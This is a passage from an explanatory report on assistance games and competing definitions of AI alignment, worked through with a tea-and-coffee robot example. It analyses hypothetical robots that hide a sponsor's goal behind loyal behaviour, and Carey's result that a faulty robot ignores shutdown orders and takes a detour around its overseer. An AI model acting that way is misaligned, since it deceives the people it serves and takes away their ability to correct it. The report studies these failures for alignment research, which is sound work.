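The symmetry depends on signals having no direct effect on reward. In a version where R carries out H's own choices, switching away from a good option lowers H's reward, so the two codes are no longer equally good. The same would happen in the kitchen if the left button also started the kettle, saving a tea lover time worth 0.1. The convention of pressing left for tea would then earn 1.05 on average and the reverse convention only 1, so only the first would be optimal, and people would have a reason to adopt it without any agreement.

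Repetition also helps, because someone who presses left for tea and gets coffee will probably press right the next day. Over 30 mornings, a person who adjusts like this gets at least 29 correct drinks from either robot that reads the buttons, and about 15 from the robot that ignores them. Real people adjust like this, so with repetition the actual-human standard also favours a robot that uses the buttons.

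Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a similar argument to defend robots that expect people to teach them. Critics worry that such robots are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about the human. They reply that these robots also respond more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control whether or not the assumptions are accurate. In the kitchen example, this holds for a person who adjusts, but a person who keeps pressing left and hoping for tea does worst with the robot that has the opposite convention.

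It can also fail if both players adjust. If H and R each reverse their convention after every wrong drink, they will still disagree every morning, and the score will stay at 0. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* avoids this by having the human change policy rarely while the assistant adapts quickly. It also lets the assistant see the reward after each round, which the original game does not.

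### Four test cases

Four more robots separate the standards by what happens inside R, rather than by what H does as in the buttons example. All four work in the kitchen from the beginning of the report, where 30% of people prefer coffee, and a person's favourite drink is worth 2 and the other drink 1.

**A robot with a badly wrong prior.** This robot reasons perfectly but starts out certain that everyone prefers tea, so it serves tea for as long as it runs. It fails the actual-human standard, because a robot with the true prior would switch to coffee after looking at the tin once. It also fails the joint standard if P₀ is the true distribution. If the designers had written this mistake into P₀, the robot would meet the joint standard by playing its half of an optimal pair, but in the wrong game. It meets the own-belief standard in both cases.

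**A well-meaning robot that miscalculates** has the correct prior and human model but makes an arithmetic error after the glance at the tin. It calculates a 45% chance of coffee instead of 54%, so it serves tea, for an expected reward of 1.46 instead of 1.54. It fails all three standards because each requires the maximum expected reward. Nearly any real assistant would also fail them, because exact planning is infeasible in all but small games.

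Relaxing the definition to accept any robot within some tolerance of the maximum, say 0.1, would allow favours to a sponsor as well as errors. Suppose a tea company has built a robot that serves tea whenever this lowers H's reward by less than 0.1. After the glance at the tin, it serves tea, as does the robot that makes the error. Both fall short of the maximum by 0.08, so the definition would accept both.

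Discounting makes this worse. With γ = 0.9 per morning, a reward on the 101st morning counts for 0.9¹⁰⁰ of its value, about 0.00003. A robot that behaved perfectly for 100 mornings and then did 1,000 units of harm would lose about 0.03 in expected reward, less than the robot that made one arithmetic mistake on the first day. A γ closer to 1 would shrink the problem, but any tolerance would still limit only the size of a shortfall, regardless of its cause.

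**A robot with another goal that has behaved identically so far.** This robot wants to sell a particular brand of coffee. It serves each person's favourite drink because it expects they will eventually trust it with the shopping. A policy specifies what the robot would do in every history that could arise, so this robot can fail all three standards before it does anything wrong. If it would buy the wrong coffee once it had the shopping list, its policy is not optimal. It also fails the own-belief standard, because it knows what H wants and would do something else.

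Watching the first 100 mornings would not reveal this, which is a problem for testers but not for the definitions. A coffee seller that never gets an opportunity to sell is a harder case. If it acts exactly as a loyal robot would after every history in the game, the two have the same policy, so it meets every definition that the loyal robot meets.

**A robot that does well by luck.** The last robot serves coffee to everyone and happens to belong to a coffee lover. It earns 2 every morning, as much as a robot that knew θ. But the standards average over everyone the robot might have served, and on that average it earns only 1.3, less than the 1.7 it would earn by always serving tea. It therefore fails the joint and actual-human standards. It also fails the own-belief standard, unless it believes that everyone prefers coffee.

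This verdict depends on which population the actual-human standard averages over, and the standard's formula does not specify one. If P_true covers all the customers of the company that sold the robot, serving coffee to everyone is a poor policy. If it covers only the household where the robot works, P_true assigns all its probability to coffee, and the lucky robot is optimal. Averaging also does not rule out luck in the design. A designer who chose the meaning of the buttons by tossing a coin might pick the convention that most people use, and the robot would then meet the standard as well as one built after years of research.

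### What "trying" captures

Christiano's definition, on which an AI is aligned with H if it is trying to do what H wants, sorts the four robots differently.

| Robot | Joint | Actual-human | Own-belief | Trying to do what H wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that everyone prefers tea | Fails | Fails | Passes | Arguably passes |
| Miscalculates | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Wants to sell coffee | Fails if it would ever act on this | Fails if it would ever act on this | Fails if it would ever act on this | Fails |
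| Serves everyone coffee, by luck to a coffee lover | Fails | Fails for a mixed population | Fails, unless it believes that everyone prefers coffee | Fails, unless it is trying to please |

Under Christiano's definition, an aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, miss a side effect, or be wrong about what H wants at a particular moment. It can even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano defines alignment this narrowly partly because he thinks getting the motive right is more urgent than removing these errors and will take different techniques.

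The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described this as splitting the problem into motivation and competence. The more common split is into definition and optimization, where researchers first specify the behaviour they want and then work out how to get it. The assistance game fits this more common split, which explains the disagreement over the robot that miscalculates. An arithmetic error is a failure of competence, so it doesn't matter under Christiano's definition, but when the standard is optimal play, any shortfall counts against the robot whatever its motive.

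Of the three standards, the own-belief standard is closest to "trying", because it judges R by what R could know. It also fits Christiano's view of when to ask questions. He says that before asking whether H prefers apples or oranges, an aligned AI should weigh how much the decision matters, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be. The kitchen robot weighed the same three things: the value of the right drink, its belief about θ, and the 0.2 penalty for asking.

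The own-belief standard has a serious weakness, however, because almost any behaviour can meet it if an observer may attribute any prior to R. For any robot that pursues a goal G of its own, such as selling coffee, there could be a second robot that wants only to serve H but is certain that H's reward function is G. The two robots do the same thing after every history, and the second meets the standard. This is the same degeneracy as in inverse reinforcement learning, except that the observer is now inferring the robot's goals. Applying the standard therefore requires evidence of R's beliefs beyond its behaviour. Designers can look up a prior that they wrote into a program, but a trained neural network may not contain one that is so clearly marked.

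Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, raised a similar difficulty with Christiano's definition. An IRL system with poor assumptions about human behaviour might infer an entirely wrong reward function, yet still be "trying" to do what the user wants and be mistaken about what that is. Kosoy asked where the line lies between being wrong about what the user wants and optimizing something unrelated. She concluded that the answer seems to depend on how people interpret the algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself. Shah, who defends Christiano's approach, replied that he would not count the system she described as aligned, though he could see the fuzziness. So even a defender of the definition limits how wrong a robot can be about H and still count as trying.

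Christiano's distinction between *de dicto* and *de re* readings of his definition helps to locate that limit. He intends the *de dicto* reading, on which the AI aims at "whatever H wants" under that description. On the *de re* reading, the AI aims at the particular thing that H in fact wants. The assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is aligned on the first reading and misaligned on the second. But a robot that aims at "whatever H wants" should act differently if it learns that H wants something else. A robot that is certain that H wants tea cannot learn this from anything H does, so it behaves as if its goal were to serve tea, even though its code may contain the phrase "what H wants".

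On this view, a policy can capture much of what people mean by a motive. It specifies what R would do for a coffee lover and for a tea lover, and how R would respond if H corrected it. This is more than a record of R's past actions can show, and it is enough to distinguish a robot that responds to H's wants from one that does not.

A policy doesn't include R's reasons for its responses. The loyal robot and the coffee seller that never gets its chance have the same policy, but only one of them is trying to help. This difference can matter even if it never affects anyone in the game, because R could face situations that the game leaves out. If S contains no state in which R holds a credit card, both robots are optimal in the game, but they may act very differently once someone hands R a card. Optimal play also doesn't constrain R in situations that have zero probability. If H never presses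 both buttons at once, R can respond to both buttons in any way and still be optimal. Knowing R's motive helps predict its behaviour in the cases that the model leaves out.

### A statement of the problem or a solution to it

The 2016 paper does not present any of these standards as a definition of an aligned robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed "a formal definition of the value alignment problem" and said that optimal solutions to the game achieve value alignment more effectively than standard IRL does. They called their reduction a useful theoretical tool, but added that optimal policy pairs are "only part of the story". They thought the story also needed an account of how two independent actors arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

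Later writers have sometimes described the game as more than this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the assistance game a "clever solution" by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, to the problem of reward functions that fail to capture what people want. Its reason is that a machine unsure whether something is a good idea will proceed cautiously, for example by asking the user. The kitchen robot does behave like this, but only because its prior gave both drinks some probability and its model of the human fitted the person. The robot that was certain about tea never asked, even though it was playing the same game.

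Christiano raised the issue in an online exchange with the AI researcher Ivan Vendrov, who had defended building AI that is uncertain about what people want. Christiano suggested that a critic's real complaint about CIRL might be that it restates the problem. On that view, CIRL could be a reasonable way to explain the problem to AI researchers without talking about robots killing people, but it would not be an approach to solving the problem, and it would be fairer to compare it with other problem statements. Vendrov agreed that CIRL is better seen as a formalization of the problem than as a solution.

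The formulas support this view. Each standard requires R to maximize an expected reward, and each takes a distribution over θ and a human policy as given. Most of the difficulty of alignment is in those two inputs. Shah made the same complaint, saying that CIRL makes some progress but partly "passes the buck" because it requires a well-specified set of possible rewards, beliefs and observation models. Vendrov was unsure whether moving the difficulty there is progress or only replaces a hard problem with an impossible one.

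A restatement can still be useful. When Vendrov discussed alignment with AI researchers, he found it very helpful to point to a precise mathematical object instead of clusters of blog posts that define terms such as "alignment" and "corrigibility". A precise statement also lets people prove things. The proof that expert demonstrations are not always H's best response showed that a standard assumption of IRL can fail even when both players want the same thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect users to depart from that assumption. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* proves limits on how close any efficient algorithm can get to the best joint policy. Proving such limits requires first replacing the phrase "trying to do what H wants" with something like the game.

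Researchers can also use the game to compare alignment methods. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, starts from Christiano's definition and argues that the main approaches of the time can all be written as instances of CIRL. They include learning rewards from demonstrations, learning them from people's choices between short clips of behaviour, imitating people directly, and training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge. The comparison shows what each method assumes about the human. Learning from demonstrations requires a person who can perform the task nearly optimally, and nobody can control a ten-armed robot or run a whole economy that well. Choosing between two clips of the robot is easier, although the clips have to be long enough to show what matters.

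A framework that fits so many methods doesn't help us choose between them. Carroll does not present CIRL as a solution either, and writes that no existing algorithm can address alignment in full generality, in theory or in practice. The restatement would be progress towards a solution if a good prior and a good human model turned out to be easier to write down than a good reward function. There is some reason to hope so, because a prior can be vague and still include the right reward function, so the designer doesn't have to identify it in advance.

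The 2016 paper ends with an aim that depends on this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that the best solution is to put no specific purpose into the machine and instead design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". This aim differs from all three standards. A robot could meet it after a bad start if its errors eventually disappeared, but the robot that was certain about tea could not, even though it never made a mistake given what it believed.

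## What happens when the prior over rewards is wrong

No amount of evidence could correct the robot that was certain about tea. Most wrong priors are easier to correct, and some do little lasting harm. To say how much a wrong prior matters, we need to know what would make a prior right. In the 2016 definition, R's prior is by assumption the distribution that θ really comes from, so this question doesn't arise.

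### What a correct prior could mean

On the strictest reading, a prior is correct if it matches how common each θ is among the people R serves. If 30% of them prefer coffee, R should start with a 30% probability that a person prefers coffee. The actual-human and own-belief standards then use the same prior, so they can disagree only if R has the wrong human model. But as with the robot that did well by luck, whether the prior is correct depends on whom we count, since a prior that is right for a company's customers as a whole may be wrong for one household.

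A looser reading requires only that the prior be a reasonable credence, given what the designers knew. Suppose they ask ten customers and find one who prefers coffee, which would happen about one time in eight if the true share is 30%, so they set R's prior for coffee to 10%. When a customer reaches for the coffee tin, R's belief in coffee rises to only 23%, and it serves tea. A robot with the correct 30% prior would reach 54% and serve coffee. On the first morning, R earns 1.70 on average and the other robot earns 1.73. R meets the own-belief standard but narrowly fails the actual-human standard, even though its designers chose the prior reasonably.

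Requiring a reasonable prior would make the own-belief standard harder to abuse, since no evidence would justify certainty that everyone wants one particular brand of coffee. But the game has no rule for which priors are reasonable, and two designers with the same evidence may disagree.

The weakest reading requires only that the prior not rule out the truth. A robot that starts with a 0.1% belief that the human wants coffee would meet this requirement. It would serve coffee lovers badly at first, and so fail the actual-human standard, but with enough evidence it would end up acting like a robot that knew θ. This is close to the aim stated at the end of the 2016 paper, that machines should converge to the right purpose.

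Even when the prior gives the true reward some probability, R needs evidence to correct its beliefs. Suppose R can learn only by asking, which lowers the reward by 0.2. R expects the answer to add about 0.001 to the reward each morning, or 0.01 in total with γ = 0.9, so it never asks and keeps serving tea to a coffee lover.

### Low probability and zero probability

If evidence arrives for free, a low prior is surprisingly easy to overcome. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds:

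odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if θ is true / probability if it is not)

Suppose R gives the true θ a probability of 0.001 (odds of 1 to 999), and each order from H is four times as likely if that θ is true as if it is not. After five orders the odds are 4⁵ to 999, or 1,024 to 999, so R gives the true θ a probability of about 0.51.

| R's prior on the true θ | After 5 orders | After 10 orders | After 15 orders |
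|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.6% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 51.2% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Making the prior a thousand times smaller delays R by only about five orders from H. H's mistakes make the delay somewhat longer. If H gives the right order four times in five and the opposite order otherwise, each mistake cancels one correct order, so R needs about eight orders on average to build a lead of five.

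A low prior on the true reward function can still do harm if R does something irreversible before evidence corrects it, such as throwing out the coffee machine on the first morning. No amount of evidence can correct a prior of zero. Few designers would assign a zero on purpose, but they do it by omission, because any list of possible reward functions gives zero probability to everything left off it.

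### Where beliefs settle when the truth is excluded

R's probabilities must add up to one even if every θ it considers is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, worked out where the probability goes when the observations are independent and come from one fixed source. Under conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the model, it gathers around the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth:

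D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the true probability of observation x and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse.

Suppose the person in the kitchen likes coffee only slightly more than tea, by 0.4 instead of 1. With β = 1, they reach for the coffee tin on 60% of mornings. R considers only coffee lovers, who would reach for it on 73% of mornings, and tea lovers, who would on 27%. The divergence from the person's actual behavior is 0.04 for the coffee lover and 0.24 for the tea lover, so R settles on the coffee lover. If the person reaches for coffee on 60 of the first 100 mornings, R's odds in favor of the coffee lover are about 200 million to one.

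R is now almost certain of something false, and more observations of the tins would only make it more confident. The error makes no difference while both drinks are in the cupboard, because coffee is the better choice anyway. But when the coffee runs out, R will make a trip to the shop that lowers the person's reward by 0.8, because it expects coffee to be worth 1 more than tea. Coffee is actually worth only 0.4 more than tea, so the person ends up 0.4 worse off.

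If the person had no preference, the two hypotheses would fit equally badly, and R's belief would wander indefinitely between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

An assistant's own actions also affect what it sees. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, studied learners of this kind, such as a firm that estimates demand for its product but leaves out its competitors' prices. They showed that the learner's belief approaches whichever hypothesis fits best given how often it has taken each action. Since the belief affects the next action, the learner's behaviour may never settle.

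For example, suppose a person asks for the other drink on 60% of mornings, whatever R serves. These requests make the person look like a tea lover while R serves coffee, and like a coffee lover once R switches to tea. R therefore keeps switching, and in the long run it serves each drink about half the time. It never learns that the person likes a change, because its prior gives that preference zero probability.

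### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

A robot with a wrong prior might do better to follow people's orders literally than to interpret them. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches in a simplified assistance game. In each round, H orders R to take an action, and R decides whether to obey. H knows θ but is only noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. Most of the analysis assumes that R's actions in one round don't affect the next.

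They measured R's autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns by deciding for itself:

Δ = E[ R(s, R's action) − R(s, H's order) ]

They proved that R's best policy is to take the action with the highest reward for the mean θ of its belief, and that Δ is then never negative. Always obeying is one of the policies open to R, so its best policy cannot do worse. The two policies are the same only if H never makes a mistake.

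In the kitchen, a person with β = 1 orders the wrong drink on 27% of mornings, so a robot that always obeys earns 1.73 on average. A robot that has learned the person's favourite can earn 2, but only by disobeying the mistaken orders. As the robot learns more, it obeys fewer of the person's orders, until it obeys only those that are best.

The theorem assumes that R's beliefs are correct. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave R the wrong set of features. The reward was a weighted sum of ten features, with weights θ, and R chose among ten actions. Some robots saw only a subset of the ten features, while others also saw features that H did not care about. In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell describes the results at three points in time.

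| R's model | At the start | After 10 orders | After 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing features | Disobeys too often and loses reward | Still disobeys too often | Still "corrects" orders that were right |
| Surplus features | No effect | Too obedient, so it misses some of H's mistakes | The loss has disappeared |

A robot with missing features could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot with surplus features still did better than blind obedience, and Hadfield-Menell calls it "ineffective, but aligned". Surplus features make the true reward less probable under the robot's prior, but the robot can still represent it by giving the irrelevant features a weight of zero. A missing feature gives the true reward zero probability, because no setting of the other weights can make up for it. The simulations drew the features independently, which puts a robot with missing features at a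 disadvantage, since in real life a feature the robot can see may partly stand in for one it can't.

A simple example shows why missing features lead to disobedience. R can serve a small, medium or large coffee, and it thinks H cares only about the amount, with a fixed value for each extra mouthful. Large is best if that value is positive, and small is best if it is negative, so no θ makes medium the best choice. When H orders a medium, R therefore treats the order as a mistake and serves one of the other sizes, however often H repeats the order. H may have ordered the medium because only that cup fits in the car's cup holder, a feature missing from R's model.

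Milli and colleagues also studied robots that use a maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes H's orders most probable. Such a robot has no prior over θ that could be wrong, although it can still be missing features. It obeys H's first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of θ would.

It is also unaffected by a wrong value of β, which only rescales its estimate of θ and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. But a wrong β can change what the optimal robot does. With the 30% prior on coffee and a true β of 1, the person's glance at the coffee tin should raise the robot's belief that they want coffee to 54%. If the robot assumes a β of 0.5, its belief rises to only 41%, and it serves tea. In general, the optimal robot is too disobedient if it underestimates β and too obedient if it overestimates it.

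The same robot can test itself for missing features. A robot with the right features that had seen only one order would nearly always choose the ordered action itself. Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot obey its first ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have chosen the ordered action based on that order alone. If it disagreed with too many orders, it concluded that its features were wrong and kept obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

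### What an omitted attribute can cost

The harm from a missing feature depends on how much R can change the world in pursuing the other features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied a robot whose objective covers only some of the attributes people value. Their robot does not learn, but an assistant with missing features is in much the same position once its belief stops changing.

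In their example, the designer of a content recommendation system cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Limited attention and screen space mean that the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best outcome is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose the designer can measure only revenue and engagement, and no score can fall below zero. A system that maximizes those two raises them to about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero. The measured total rises from 10 to 14.1, but the total the designer cares about falls from 20 to 14.1.

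This illustrates their first theorem. If more of every attribute is better, and the attributes compete for limited resources, a robot that settles at a best state for its objective will have driven every attribute the objective omits to its minimum. Any amount above the minimum takes up resources that the robot could have used for an attribute the objective includes.

Suppose a kitchen robot divides its time between the quality of the coffee, x, and the tidiness of the kitchen, y, with x + y at most 0. The person's reward is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so each improvement in x or y is worth less than the one before. The robot's objective includes only x, so it lets y fall to its minimum to make x as high as possible. If that minimum is low enough, the person's loss can be arbitrarily large.

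| Coffee quality x | Tidiness y | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −148.4 |

The coffee gets better at every step, but by the last one the improvement is worth almost nothing and the mess is very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens for any choice of included attributes, provided that going far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable and that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second condition matters because if the kitchen could never get worse than y = −1, the person's reward would never fall below −3.1.

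An objective that leaves nothing out can still go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose reward function is correct except that it gives a small reward for one intermediate step. In the paper's example, the agent receives a reward of M for reaching the real goal, but must then wait a very long time before it can try again. If it stays at the intermediate step, it receives M/20 every time. Staying there gives a higher average reward, so the agent never goes on to the goal. In the same way, a kitchen robot that values a full coffee tin a little for its own sake might never open it. Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagree about how often errors this small would have such large effects.

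### A sign error

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a small game in which a single programming error makes R ignore H's instructions. R chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. H knows θ and tells R which action to take.

In 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and R believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, and the safe action is worth only 1. R chooses the risky action whatever H says, because no value of θ makes the safe action best. R assumes that H makes a mistake less than 1% of the time, and it treats the order to play safe as one of these mistakes.

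A shutdown order makes no difference if R can decide whether to follow it. The faulty R expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it carries on. Carey compares this with a robot whose code makes it shut down whenever H orders it to. The last column of the table assumes H always orders the safe action first and orders a shutdown if R takes the risky one.

| Case | Chance | Best reward if R decides for itself | Reward with hard-coded shutdown |
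|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0, R works | 45% | 2 | 1 |
| θ = 0, R is faulty | 5% | 2 | 0 |
| θ = 1, R works | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| θ = 1, R is faulty | 5% | −50 | 0 |
| Expected reward | | −1.05 | 0.9 |

The −50 occurs in only 5% of cases, but it lowers the expected reward by 2.5, more than H can make up elsewhere, so the game is not worth playing. With the hard-coded shutdown, H gets 0.9, and could get 1.45 by ordering the risky action when θ = 0 and saving the shutdown for faulty robots when θ = 1.

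The theorem that autonomy never hurts requires R to have the correct posterior over θ and the correct reward for each θ, so it does not apply to the faulty robot. That robot has the right probabilities for θ = 0 and θ = 1 but the wrong reward function for θ = 1. In effect, it gives zero probability to a person who would lose 50. Carey notes that an error in the prior itself could cause the same problem.

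This is a strong argument against defining alignment by the own-belief standard alone. The faulty robot meets that standard because it maximizes H's expected reward according to its own prior and human model. Adding the hard-coded shutdown makes H far better off, but the robot then fails the standard because it shuts down even when it believes that carrying on would be better.

Hard-coding helps only if R cannot bypass it. In another version of the game, R can reach the risky outcome by a route that gives H no chance to order a shutdown. The faulty robot takes that route because it expects H to press the button by mistake occasionally. Carey considers giving R a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robot shuts down too and the game has no value. Giving R exactly the reward it would otherwise have received works if bypassing H reduces R's reward, but fails if it increases that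 reward even slightly.

The self-test that Milli and colleagues proposed would not catch every error either. Suppose R's world model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and R always carries out the bad one. When H orders the good one, the order matches R's prediction because R can't tell the two apart. R therefore passes the test, stops obeying, and does the bad action from then on.

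### Wider priors

The faulty robot would have behaved well if it had allowed for its programmer's mistakes. Suppose it gives a 10% probability to the sign being wrong and assumes that H errs with probability 0.5% when choosing between the two actions. H then orders the safe action. If the sign is right, the order must be a mistake, and the joint probability is 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045. If the sign is wrong and θ = 1, R should expect this order, and the joint probability is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.995 ≈ 0.0498. After this order, R is about 91% sure that the risky action would lose 50, so it plays safe. A 1% prior probability of a sign error would also be enough.

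Milli and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their simulations and recommend giving R too many features rather than too few. But a designer has to think of each error in advance to give it a probability. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could also contain errors.

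The main drawback is computation. Suppose there are 20 features, and H might like, dislike or ignore each of them. That gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible reward functions. If all of them start out equally likely and each order favours the true one by 4 to 1 over every rival, 16 orders are enough to make it more likely than not. But a robot that updates its beliefs exactly has to keep track of 3.5 billion probabilities, and each additional feature triples that number. Orders that give no information about some features would also slow learning. Kleijn and van der Vaart's results likewise give slower convergence for more complex models.

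Using a language model is one way to avoid listing every possibility beforehand. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) define an "open-universe" assistance game in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. In this game, H has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change during a conversation. Someone shopping for a cake might start with "buy cake ingredients", then add that the cake is for 12 people, and later that it must contain no dairy. Exact inference is intractable in this game too. The system in the paper uses a language model to propose goals, remove those that no longer fit and rank the rest, and Ma, Qu and colleagues do not claim that the result is optimal.

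One of their tests used 30 multiple-choice questions to separate ranking goals from thinking of them. When the list of candidates was certain to include the right answer, their best ranking method found it every time. When a language model had to propose the candidates, the same method was right only 33% of the time, and every other method they tried scored between 27% and 37%. Part of the gap may arise because seeing the options makes a question easier, and the test is small. Still, the result suggests that ranking goals is easier than thinking of them. Goals that nobody has proposed get zero probability, as in an ordinary prior, but in an open-universe game the system can add a goal later and give it a nonzero probability.

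On full tasks, including shopping, household robotics and coding, at least one version of the system matched or beat systems that kept no explicit list of goals. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Designers usually do write down a reward function, and it is often wrong in ways that they would recognize if they saw the results. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that R should treat this stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as the definition of it. They assume that a designer tends to choose a reward function that leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. If w is the true list of weights and w̃ the stated one, then

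P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β × w · φ̃ )

where φ̃ is the list of feature totals that R would expect to collect by following w̃ in the training environment. This is the noisily rational human again, except that the choice is now which reward function to write down. A higher β means a more skilful designer. R combines the formula with a prior over w to get a posterior.

The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot that has to reach a target across a map. The designer, Alice, expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward function that favours dirt. The robot then encounters lava. If it takes Alice's reward function literally, it drives straight across, because the function doesn't penalize lava. A robot that uses inverse reward design infers that any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on Alice's maps, so the lack of a penalty is no evidence that lava is safe.

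The same reasoning would help with the sign error. The correct and faulty reward functions agree whenever θ = 0, so if a designer had tested R only in that case, R should still treat both as possible. It can do so only if its prior includes both.

R may cross lava even when it is uncertain whether lava is harmful. Suppose R thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10, and crossing it saves time worth 2. The expected value of crossing is 2, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had R sample several lists of reward weights from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. In this example, the worst case for crossing is −8, so R goes around the lava.

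All three standards require R to maximize expected reward, so planning for the worst is not optimal play. Given its own beliefs, R should have crossed the lava, but if everyone R might serve hates lava, going round is the right choice by the actual-human standard. A designer could get the same behaviour without breaking the own-belief standard by giving unfamiliar terrain a negative average value in the prior, but would still have to choose a good prior.

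In the simulations, the training maps had no lava and the test maps were 5% lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and received only a list of 50 sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when the stated reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The cautious robot did worse because its inference was harder when the stated reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings.

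Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out several limits of their method. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a giant pot of gold. The formula treats designers' errors as random, although real designers may make the same mistake every time. Computing the posterior exactly requires summing over every reward function that Alice might have written and solving a planning problem for each, so they approximated it.

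Most importantly, the method works only if the prior includes something close to the true reward. If R saw each type of terrain only as a colour code, and the reward had to be a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, there might be no weights that described what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows the true reward to come from a different set than the rewards a designer can write down, but its method still needs a prior over that set and a feasible way to approximate the posterior.

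Another approach is to accept that the objective will be incomplete and let H revise it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that H can always gain for a while by giving R a list of the attributes that matter most at the margin, then changing the list as conditions change. In the kitchen, H would add tidiness to the list once the mess began to matter more than better coffee. The guarantee assumes that R lets other things get worse only where this serves its objective, and that R changes the world slowly enough for H to react. Without the first assumption, the best H can guarantee is a gain of zero, by switching R off at once.

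If R can also keep every unlisted attribute constant, repeatedly revising the objective leads to the best possible state. To keep them constant, R would need to know what those attributes are or leave almost everything alone. H must also remain able to revise the objective, but the faulty robot in Carey's game took a detour to prevent such revisions.

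## What happens when the model of human behaviour is wrong

Even with a perfect prior, a robot can't learn from what people do unless it has a human model. Suppose two kitchen robots start with the correct 30% prior for coffee, and both see the person reach for the coffee tin. One assumes that people reach for the drink they want, with β = 1, so its belief in coffee rises to 54% and it serves coffee. The other assumes, with the same amount of noise, that people clear away the tin they don't want. On that model, a coffee lover touches the coffee tin on 27% of mornings and a tea lover on 73%, so the robot's belief in coffee falls to

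0.27 × 0.30 / (0.27 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.70) ≈ 14%

and it serves tea. More evidence only drives the two robots further apart. If the person reaches for the coffee tin on 73 of the next 100 mornings, one robot will be almost certain that they love coffee and the other almost certain that they love tea. Both robots meet the own-belief standard.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Watching people for longer cannot show which robot has the right model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything about how the person pursues their goals, including biases and mistakes. To make the problem as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the robot knows the person's complete policy π. The robot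 must then find a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

Every reward function R is compatible with every policy π, because there is a planner that outputs π whatever the reward function is. The table shows some ways to explain why a person makes coffee every morning.

| What the person wants | How they choose | How a robot could help |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee more than tea | They pick what they want most | Serve coffee |
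| Tea more than coffee | They pick what they want least | Serve tea |
| Nothing in particular | They follow a fixed habit | It makes no difference |
| To do whatever they are doing at each moment | They pick what they want most | Leave them alone |

This problem is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found. If a robot knows that a person acts optimally, it can rule out many reward functions by watching the person in enough different environments. But if it doesn't know how rational the person is, all four explanations can still predict the same behaviour in every environment.

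The robot can't find a safe compromise between the explanations either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that every policy has, under some reward function, at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose each drink has a value between −1 and 1. A robot that always serves tea loses 2 if the person values coffee at 1 and tea at −1. If it chooses the drink by tossing a coin each morning, it loses 1 on average in the worst case, and no policy has a lower worst-case loss.

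This is a problem for the actual-human standard, which draws θ from its true distribution and so assumes that each person has a true θ. Two designers could agree about everything a person would ever do but disagree about that person's θ, and therefore about whether a robot meets the standard.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

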